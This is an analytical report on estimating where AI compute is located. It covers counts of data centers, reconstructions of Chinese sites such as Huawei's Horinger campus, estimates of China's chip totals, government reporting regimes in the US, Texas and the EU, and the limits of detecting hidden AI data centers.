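Epoch AI uses customs records to help estimate which countries AI chips end up in, but not the specific sites. Since 2022, 72% of global AI compute has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including chips made in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The other 18% or so went to the rest of the world. For questions about national shares, these figures are more useful than a list missing half the sites, although customs records don't accurately capture smuggled chips.

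### Why simple counts disagree

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of data centers, even though counting them sounds easier than estimating H100e. The journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote in *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers* (September 2026) that he gave up on an article because he couldn't find out how many data centers companies had built in the US in 2025, or whether the pace was rising. He had read dozens of pieces about the backlash against data centers, and none was clear on this.

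One reason is that the federal government doesn't really treat "data center" as a regulatory category, so there is no official definition to count by. In Loudoun County, Virginia, NTT has two data centers, VA-1 and VA-2, with a Greek restaurant and a concrete-coating business between them. They could count as one site or two. The buildings on Amazon's New Carlisle campus are further apart than NTT's, but Epoch AI lists the campus as a single data center.

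Secrecy is another reason. Someone who works on data center deals for a large technology company told Yglesias that companies treat some of the necessary information as trade secrets. That person's team knew only roughly what its competitors were building.

National counts of data centers depend heavily on definitions. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's figures of more than 3,000 operating data centers in February 2026 and at least 1,500 in development. In October, the tracker Cleanview counted 1,333 operating and 2,359 planned. Pew's operating count is more than twice Cleanview's, but its count of planned centers may be far lower.

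Cleanview most likely counts fewer operating sites than Pew because it leaves out many small facilities. Pew found that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas and 89% are within five miles of another one, which suggests that its count includes many small city buildings. The eight months between the two counts can't explain the gap, since the later count has fewer operating sites. Nor can Cleanview's practice of listing buildings separately, which would raise its count. The counts of planned sites probably differ because "planned" can mean anything from a project announced in a press release to a building that already has a roof.

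Yglesias found the same problem when he compared Pew's ranking of states with one from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. The Manhattan Institute had Virginia more than twice as far along as Texas, while Pew had the two much closer. Pew counted data centers, while the Manhattan Institute counted gigawatts, used different underlying data, and had a much looser definition of a plan.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. American data centers of all kinds use about 3.4 times as much electricity as China's (29.2 gigawatts against 8.5), according to the *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from IDCA, an industry body that combines public reports with private information from governments and companies. By Epoch AI's shares, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023, according to *More than Meets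 the AI* (Hanso, 2025), but Liang counts only three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest AI data centers. All of these figures could be right, because most data centers contain few AI chips.

### China without permits

China is the largest case where the evidence is limited. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' AI clusters and warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

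Trackers can photograph a Chinese data center as easily as an American one, but they have less to check the photographs against. Epoch AI's work on Chinese sites relies on company statements and short official notices rather than permits that list every generator. Substations, which helped outsiders estimate the power supply in Memphis, are also less useful in China because they are often enclosed and can be identified only by the cables coming out.

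Plans can be even harder to document. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek is building a data center in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw about a gigawatt. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there, for inference only, on a schedule that depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Someone tracking a project of this size in Texas could probably also look for an air permit.

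### Reconstructing Huawei's Horinger site

The most detailed public reconstruction of a Chinese site is Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a condensed account.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Epoch AI excluded the north zone because it has too little cooling for AI. One roof there had three cooling towers and another had no visible cooling. Nothing had changed in at least six months, so it was unlikely that the cooling was still being installed. That left four apparently complete AI buildings, two in the west and two in the south.

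Epoch AI's cooling model then gave an estimate of 286 MW of IT power for the four buildings, or about 217 MW after multiplying by 76% to account for empty racks. One building wasn't running yet, and Epoch AI counts 170 MW for the other three.

Epoch AI dates the growth of the campus as follows.

| Date | Change | IT power in use | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First building starts up | 42 MW | 19,000 |
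| May 2026 | Second building | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Fourth building | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (estimate) | Fifth building | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The most useful evidence for the fourth building was a local government notice that a "completion acceptance filing" had gone through around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished and allowed three more months for installing servers.

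Finally, Epoch AI inferred which chips each building held by matching its start date to the models on sale at the time, assuming that Huawei installs chips four months after selling them. It estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs make up nearly all of the 81,000 H100e.

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, an almost fourfold range for one of the best-documented sites in China. Even 141,000 H100e would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity, so the study's main conclusion, that Horinger is far smaller than the largest American site, holds across the whole interval. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 has since grown, and the share is now closer to 5%.

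Huawei's chips may also perform worse in practice than their specifications imply. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). At that rate, the 105,000 chips would match about 63,000 H100s.

After a broad search of China's main data center hubs, Cottier and Bye concluded that two other AI sites are probably as large as Horinger or slightly larger. One, in Wuhu, also belongs to Huawei. The other is a campus that the data center company VNET is building in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100 equivalents. It lists ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as the chips' owner and user, but marks both as speculative.

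The type of chip at Ulanqab is also an inference. If the chips are all 910Cs, there are about 160,000 of them, more than a sixth of the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. This is possible, but ByteDance has also relied heavily on Nvidia chips, and different chips would change the estimate.

### How much compute does China have in total?

Counting chips without looking for buildings provides an independent check on the site figures. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, does this by adding up the AI chips Chinese companies can get through every channel.

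| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first and third rows are the most reliable because they rest largely on companies' public reports. The smuggling figure is much less certain. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of one newly reported case, an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is somewhat higher, though each median falls within the other's range.

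ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, which started from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Its author worked separately and compared notes only at the end, and both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but two very uncertain estimates can match by chance, and ChinaTalk is confident only that its number is within an order of magnitude of the true one.

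About a million of the 2.8 million H100e is outside China. The other three rows add up to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 10%, which is based on customs records. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took most of its figures for Huawei and Nvidia chips from Epoch AI.

Horinger and Ulanqab together hold about 204,000 H100e. If Wuhu holds about as much as Horinger, the three sites would have roughly 300,000, about a sixth of China's earlier total of 1.8 million. Their share of the current total would be smaller, because that total has since grown. The rest must be in smaller sites or in large ones that trackers have not yet measured.

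### What the official Chinese figures mean

China's government publishes totals for the country's AI compute without specifying the number format they assume. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that put the total at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, but chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 manages 989 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The official total is therefore about 1.6 million H100 equivalents if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones.

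The 16-bit reading fits ChinaTalk's 1.8 million much better, and figures for Inner Mongolia also support it. In May 2026, Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reported that the region had 277 exaflops of AI compute (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), or about 17% of the national total. This implies a national total of about 1,600 exaflops, in line with the speech. The region's 277 exaflops would be about 280,000 H100e if measured in 16-bit operations, or 140,000 if measured in 8-bit operations. Epoch AI estimates that two campuses in the region, Horinger and Ulanqab, together had 164,000 H100e that month, which is more than the 8-bit total for the whole region. Either the official figure is in 16-bit operations or Epoch AI's estimates are too high.

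If the 16-bit reading is right, the official total and the outside estimates broadly agree, and there is little sign that the government is greatly exaggerating or hiding how much AI compute the country has. But the official figure doesn't show where any of it is. It also isn't comparable with the government's earlier target of 300 exaflops for 2025, which Hanso reports, because that target covered all of the country's computing and was measured in 32-bit operations.

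Regional plans are a poor guide to what exists. Trivium China found that operating projects accounted for only 7.46% of Inner Mongolia's planned investment, so adding up such announcements would give a total many times too high.

### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the hardest for ChinaTalk to estimate. Most are in Southeast Asia, and the largest uncertainty is over a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say. It then had to include a multiplier to account for rented computing that nobody has discovered.

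Rented capacity may be growing fast. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts it at 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast dates from October, before the US began requiring licences for some of these arrangements, so it may be too high.

Even the host government can lack records of who is buying AI chips. On 1 December 2026, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* reported that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked the United States to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into his country. He told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce American export rules because they didn't have proper records of the customers.

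Trade statistics suggest that some chips don't stay in Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but countries' trade records often disagree for more ordinary reasons. A map based only on Malaysia's records would put any chips that did move on in the wrong country.

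Public evidence on the Gulf mostly covers individual projects, such as Khazna's site in Ajman. There seems to be no estimate for the region that adds up chips from every source, as ChinaTalk's does for China. Outsiders can therefore check whether an announced building exists, but they have little to compare a regional total with.

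## What do governments know that the public does not?

US government agencies together know more about individual data centers than the public does, but the information is spread across different offices. No agency is known to have a list of the large AI sites with their owners, users and chips. In 2024, federal officials tried to collect the location and computing power of the largest AI clusters, but the effort ended in 2025. The federal energy statistics agency plans a national survey of data centers for 2027, but it would publish only totals.

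US law lets federal agencies demand much more than they have collected so far, and they keep part of what they collect confidential. An outsider therefore can't tell from the published data how much an agency knows, or how much it could find out if it asked. (Intelligence agencies may know more still, especially about foreign sites, but they don't publish it.)

### What agencies have on file

Local officials often know who is behind a project, but a nondisclosure agreement keeps them from saying so. State agencies hold the air permits for backup generators, which trackers have to look up one site at a time. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has begun requesting this information from air-permitting agencies in all 50 states, Washington DC and five territories through a form called EIA-860S, according to a comment letter from State Attorneys General (2026). EIA introduced the form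 as an emergency measure and proposed in March 2026 to extend it.

EIA could use a complete inventory of backup generators to estimate facility power nationally, as Epoch AI does for individual sites, though the estimates would be too low for some of the largest AI sites. EIA would also have to separate data centers from hospitals and other places with backup generators.

Grid operators are also building records of large electricity customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, has approved a requirement for utilities in PJM to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry. PJM is the grid that serves much of the eastern US, including northern Virginia. This information is second-hand, from 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on the legal news site JD Supra. It is unclear whether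 other grids have the same rule, whether the entries name the company behind a shell company, and whether the public will be able to read them.

If the 50 MW refers to facility power, it corresponds to about 36 to 42 MW of IT power. A site that size full of GB200s would have the computing power of roughly 43,000 to 50,000 H100s. The registry could therefore include many sites below 100 MW, which Epoch AI treats as low priority. But a data center that generates all its own power might never appear in the registry, because it isn't a utility's customer.

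The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to approve standards for data centers of at least 50 MW that connect to high-voltage lines. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert urging the collection of detailed data on computing loads, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026).

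A registry of large customers may not show which planned sites get built. In October 2026 the Energy Department told FERC that continuously tracking whether projects enter service, shrink or get cancelled would help assign grid costs to the right customers, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). This suggests PJM doesn't yet track projects that way.

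### From voluntary pilots to Form EIA-872

EIA has had the legal power to demand data from data centers for decades. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to the agency that the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 covers facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". But EIA had never run a mandatory survey of data centers. Federal agencies have also had little compliance reporting to draw on, because no legally binding energy standards apply explicitly to private data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

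On 25 March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies: an online survey in Texas, another in Washington state, and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington DC. The agency had identified 196 companies operating data centers in these places and planned to ask each about at least one of its sites. The pilots could test the questions but couldn't produce a complete list of data centers, even if every company answered.

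Two weeks later, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Warren in a letter that her office published that the pilots were a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey. EIA (2026) also promised a second round of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September. The topics included electricity consumption, on-site power generation, floor area, year of construction, cooling, Power Usage Effectiveness and "server metrics". The senators announced the result in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), a premature title because EIA had only stated a plan.

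EIA formally proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, in a Federal Register notice on 27 November. It would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, about what seven of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks draw. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each needing about 8.7 hours. At EIA's assumed hourly rate, each response would cost about $830. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval.

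The notice doesn't say whether answering would be mandatory, according to Voltgrid News, but Abbey's letter suggests it would be. The notice also doesn't list the questions, referring instead to "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics", which is broad enough to include IT power and cooling. The "server metrics" in the pilots might have included information about chips, but neither EIA's announcement nor Abbey's letter mentions AI chips or the companies whose models run on a site. Anyone who wants EIA to ask about these has until late January to request it.

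The expected number of respondents is close to Cleanview's count of 1,333 operating data centers and less than half of Pew's. The match with Cleanview is probably a coincidence, because EIA would treat buildings that share power and cooling as one campus, according to 商傳媒, while Cleanview often lists them separately.

EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law also bars agencies from using identifiable answers for regulation or law enforcement. EIA could therefore learn the IT power of nearly every large AI site in the country, but the officials responsible for AI policy might still be unable to use the site-level figures.

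According to the instructions for EIA's Form EIA-930, which covers the operation of the electric grid, everything reported on the form is public and EIA may release it with company names attached. One argument for keeping the data center survey results confidential is that companies would probably answer more willingly.

The 2027 survey would also lag, because it would collect data for 2026. At the recent pace, the record for computing capacity at a single site more than triples in a year, so the official totals will be well out of date for the largest sites by the time they are published.

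### What happened when Texas asked

A Texas survey on water use suggests that it could matter a great deal whether the national survey is mandatory. The state's Public Utility Commission asked data center companies about their water consumption, cooling and electricity demand, and whether they had their own power plants. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that fewer than a third replied. The 28 companies that replied described 92 facilities at various stages of development.

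At a hearing in June, state representative Brad Buckley said, "Bad data, bad study." The companies that didn't answer the survey may also differ from those that did, in which case the 92 facilities would be a poor guide to the rest. Governor Greg Abbott later said that the companies that didn't answer had failed to comply with state law, but they don't seem to have faced any immediate penalty.

In August Abbott went further and ordered the commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit the data centers waiting for a connection. Any project that fails to comply "will be denied connection to the Texas grid", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

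ERCOT is checking whether the largest projects are ready to build and surveying developers about the projects' effects on local communities. The readiness check covers about 300 data centers of 75 MW or more, Utility Dive reported, while the community survey covers projects of 25 MW or more. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* gives 300 projects, 90% of them data centers, which would be about 270. Gov. Abbott wanted answers about the projects' use of energy, water and public funds. ERCOT released its community survey questions on 18 September, according to *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (Weber, 2026).

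The audit also asks who owns and controls each project, which could expose some of the companies behind shell companies. But Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* points out that Abbott's letter didn't specify how much detail about corporate structure developers had to give. A developer might be able to comply by naming a holding company. Even full ownership details wouldn't necessarily identify the tenant, let alone the AI company renting the tenant's chips.

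According to Holland & Knight (2026), state regulators told lawmakers on 19 August that their agencies have no explicit authority over the community questions and would rely on voluntary attestations. Because companies want a grid connection, they have a much stronger incentive to respond than they did to the water survey. But that incentive doesn't ensure accurate answers, and it doesn't apply to data centers that are already running or don't need the grid. ERCOT expected to finish in mid-December. In its early coverage, The Texas Tribune reported that nobody yet knew how regulators and lawmakers would use the information.

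### Asking the utilities instead

A new federal law, the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has a section on the "collection of data on computational load entities". President Trump signed the act on 3 December 2026, and it makes operators of large computing facilities pay the transmission costs assigned to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Most coverage has concentrated on those costs and on the act's changes to federal permitting, which are the focus of Patel's *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (2026).

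That section requires EIA to add computing sites to its existing Form 861, 商傳媒 reports. Utilities and other electricity companies fill in this form every year, according to EIA's instructions. Because utilities meter the electricity they deliver, this could give EIA fairly complete figures for electricity bought from the grid, even if data centers ignore surveys.

A utility knows the name on the contract and the size of the connection, but it usually has no reason to know which chips are in the data center or whose models they run. Its figures can also leave out power generated on site, such as by the gas turbines at Colossus.

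### The 2023 order on large clusters

The federal government once planned to ask about AI computing directly. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

Until the department chose another definition, the order applied to machines in a single data center that were linked by fast networking and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training. In 8-bit operations, that is:

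10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100e

The order didn't specify a number format, and in 16-bit operations the threshold would have been about 101,000 H100s. Very few sites could have met either threshold in September 2024, when the largest had about 100,000 H100 equivalents. A data center with GB200 chips now reaches the lower threshold at about 42 MW of IT power, and the five largest known sites exceed it by a factor of 15 to 29. PJM's registry of large loads happens to start at about the same size, 50 MW.

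The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in 2024, and in September it proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalised the rule.

The department may still have answers from the pilot survey, but they would be badly out of date. They were also never meant for the public, since the Defense Production Act protects confidential business information. The order would have given a list of the largest clusters to the government but not to researchers.

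The companies that reported clusters for that list also wouldn't have had to name the users. The company that had a cluster was responsible for reporting it, so at Stargate Abilene the report would presumably have come from Oracle, not OpenAI. A separate part of the order required developers to report on training their most powerful models, and officials might have matched the two sets of reports.

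### Does any current rule replace it?

No current federal or state rule appears to require companies to report the location and computing power of all large AI clusters in the US. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a president could probably try again to require such reports without a new law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A similar Illinois law adds independent audits from 2028. These duties concern how a company manages the risks of its models and don't require a full list of its data centers. The laws also generally don't cover a cloud company that owns chips but develops no frontier models, which would leave out Oracle's role at Abilene, for example.

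A federal rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Applicants will presumably have to tell the Commerce Department where the chips are and who the Chinese customer is, so officials could learn who uses some sites, while outsiders can only guess.

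But the rule covers only one group of users. A data center serving only American developers has no reason to apply for a licence, and a company that evades the rule won't apply either. Export-control law also keeps licence applications confidential. The US government might soon know much more than the public about places like Johor in Malaysia, where ChinaTalk found its largest uncertainty about rented chips. It may already know more than Malaysia does. Malaysia's trade minister seemed to think so when he asked Washington for the names of chip importers.

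### What the European Union collects

The European Union already requires reporting from data centers. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, half of EIA's proposed threshold, and exempts those used exclusively for defence or civil protection. A 2024 European Commission regulation lists what companies must file every year.

They report a data center's name, location, owner, operator and start date. They also report its installed IT power, floor area, energy and water use, waste heat, and server and storage capacity. For most large AI sites in the US, an outsider would have to piece these facts together from permits, company statements and satellite images.

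European officials still don't get all the information they would need to estimate computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). Server capacity is a general measure of performance, and companies don't have to list the type or number of their AI chips. They also don't have to name the AI developers that use a site.

| | 2023 US order | Form EIA-872 | EU reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | Proposed for 2027 | In force |
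| Threshold | 10^20 operations per second | 1 MW of IT power | 0.5 MW of IT power |
| Location | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Capacity | Computing power | Energy use, probably IT power | Energy use and IT power |
| AI chips | Only their total computing power | Not mentioned so far | No |
| AI developer using the site | Not in the cluster report | Not mentioned so far | No |
| Public results | None planned | National totals | Totals for each country and the EU |

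The directive requires owners and operators to make their information public, except where the law protects trade secrets and confidentiality. This exception matters a lot because the Commission's regulation treats the figures for individual data centers in its database as confidential and provides for publishing only totals. So unless the owner has published the figure, a researcher looking for the IT power of a particular site in Ireland or Spain is not much better off than one studying a site in Ohio.

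Europe's reporting also covers a relatively small part of the world's AI compute, since the EU shares the 18% or so outside the US and China with the Gulf, Southeast Asia and the rest of the world. The published totals may still be useful for smaller member states with few data centers, where a single large AI campus could noticeably raise the country's total IT power from one year to the next. A tracker who already knew about the campus could use the increase to check an estimate of its size.

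## Could a large AI data center go undetected?

A site as big as today's largest AI data centers would be very hard to hide, but one with tens of thousands of H100 equivalents (H100e) might escape notice if a government tried to hide it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites down to about 10,000 H100e when nobody is hiding them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The largest single site in September 2024 had 100,000 H100e, about 7% of what Colossus 2 holds now.

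### Hiding a name and hiding a building

American companies mostly hide who is behind a data center rather than the project itself. In Mason County, Kentucky, residents knew roughly where a planned data center would be, and what it was for, more than a year before they learned that it was Meta's.

An undeclared site is a data center that should have been reported to an authority, such as a national regulator or the inspectors of an international agreement, but was hidden from it. The owner has to keep the facility itself secret for as long as it runs. A government owner may also control the offices that would normally hold permits and power records.

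Experience with commercial secrecy is weak evidence about whether an undeclared site could stay hidden. Meta stayed anonymous for 19 months, but that doesn't show that anyone could hide a campus that size. Epoch AI has identified 99 sites, but their owners don't seem to have tried to hide the buildings, so trackers might not find a site that was deliberately concealed.

Epoch AI's coverage figure isn't a detection rate either, because much of the unmapped compute is probably in small or older sites that nobody is hiding. *How to Catch a GPU* also uses the 15% figure from November 2025, but coverage has since reached 46%.

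### A test on satellite images

The limit of 10,000 H100e relies heavily on one experiment. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to recognise data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

*How to Catch a GPU* doesn't give the number of larger sites, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If a program detects all *n* sites in a random sample, the highest miss rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

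Highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This comes to 26% for 10 sites, 6% for 50 and 3% for 100. Even if the program found all ten of ten sites, it might still miss one large data center in four. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that missed only half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time.

The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate either, and in a wide search false alarms could matter more than misses. Suppose analysts scan a million buildings, of which 500 are data centers above 10 MW. If the program finds all 500 but wrongly flags 1% of the others, the analysts will have about 10,500 buildings to check, and only one in 21 will be a data center of that size.

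Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis. They argue that one is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. That is reasonable, but one study of unknown size doesn't show that detection is reliable.

Researchers have been training models to recognise data centers in satellite images for at least a decade. An early example is Buskirk's 2016 thesis, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*. More recent results are still modest. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested how well general-purpose image models recognise ten kinds of infrastructure. The best model's F1 score for data centers was about 0.51, roughly what a model would get if it found half of the data centers and half of its alarms were correct. A baseline with random features scored 0.29. No model scored above 0.20 for transmission substations,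 another sign that trackers look for.

These scores don't contradict Clymer's result. The researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each model, so a program built to recognise data centers would probably do better. They also treated all data centers as a single class, so the scores don't show whether large ones were easier to recognise. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that a near-perfect automatic search is already available.

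Correctly detecting a data center doesn't show whether it is for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) tried to identify AI-oriented sites using a model trained on public information about data centers' infrastructure. Because such information is sparse, the study didn't assume that sites without evidence of AI were non-AI sites. It describes the result as a screen that raises the odds of finding AI sites, not as a way to classify every data center as AI or non-AI.

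### How the signs fade with size

A data center stands out mainly because of its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what that equipment would look like for data centers of different sizes, assuming about 1 MW for every 1,000 H100e. The table below follows their analysis, except that the equipment in the first row is scaled up from the second row.

| Capacity | Power | Cooling equipment | How much it stands out |
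|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | About ten times as much as at 10,000 H100e | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Looks like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary outdoor condensers | Fits in a 12-metre container |

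Cooling equipment changes most sharply between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e, because large cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a big group of towers beside a small building is suspicious. At 100 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles the packaged air conditioning found on 43% of all US commercial buildings.

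AI data centers don't always follow this pattern. Stargate Abilene uses air-cooled chillers even though it is one of the largest sites in the world, so the amount of equipment can be a better clue than the type. Someone who searched only for unusual cooling could also miss Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

The limit should also rise above 10,000 H100e over time, because outsiders detect a site by its heat, and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. If satellites can reliably detect only sites above 10 MW, the limit would be about five times higher at the density that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. The Huawei chips at Horinger would need about 21 MW to provide 10,000 H100e, so a site using them should be easier to find.

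### Would its electricity use give it away?

Data centers often use electricity at a fairly steady rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW customer, but it might not know that the customer was running AI chips.

One reason a large AI data center might go undetected is that there are many other data centers. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide (70% confidence interval) exceeded 10 MW. They thought this was probably an undercount, partly because they were missing data centers in China. Hanso's figure of 633 "hyperscale and large" Chinese data centers in 2023 also suggests an undercount, although some of those may have been below 10 MW. Pilz and Heim's estimate also predates most of the AI construction boom.

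Pilz and Heim estimated that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 are above 1 MW. The lower limit should be 335, because the number above 10 MW could be that low. With either limit, the range is too wide to say how many buildings a search would have to rule out.

Sites in other industries could also be mistaken for AI data centers based on their power use. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. At 1 MW, large hotels and cold-storage warehouses become possible matches, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of mid-size commercial customers in the US alone.

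Power records are still useful when combined with images. The records may show that an ordinary-looking building uses a suspicious amount of electricity, and images may show that a steady industrial load belongs to a paper mill. An outside government can use satellites without permission, but it needs access to airspace to fly drones and a utility's help to get power records. A state hiding a data center could refuse both.

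### How many chips could be in hidden sites?

Chip sales give a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's data, which don't trace 4.5 million of about 20 million H100 equivalents to a named company. They think investigators could probably trace much of this as well, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

A million H100e is too high a limit for a single hidden site. That many would need about 830 MW of IT power with GB200s or 1,450 MW with H100s, which would make the site one of the three largest known AI data centers. The same chips would fill 10 to 100 sites if they were divided into clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

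The figure of a million may be too low as a limit on the total in all hidden sites, partly because the count stops at the end of 2025. If the world total has since grown to about 47 million H100e and the same share is unaccounted for, the figure would now be about 2.3 million. The figure of a million also assumes that investigators could trace many chips they haven't traced so far, including some of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI assigns to China as a group. Inspectors from another country might not get the Chinese records they would need to trace those chips.

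Smuggling makes the bound even less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so most of the median estimate consists of chips that nobody has documented individually. These figures estimate how many chips are missing from the records, but those chips may well be in data centers that are plainly visible from above, so the figures don't measure how many are in hidden buildings.

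Knowing who owns the chips doesn't guarantee knowing where they are, so the bound works only if the named owners can show inspectors the location of all their chips.

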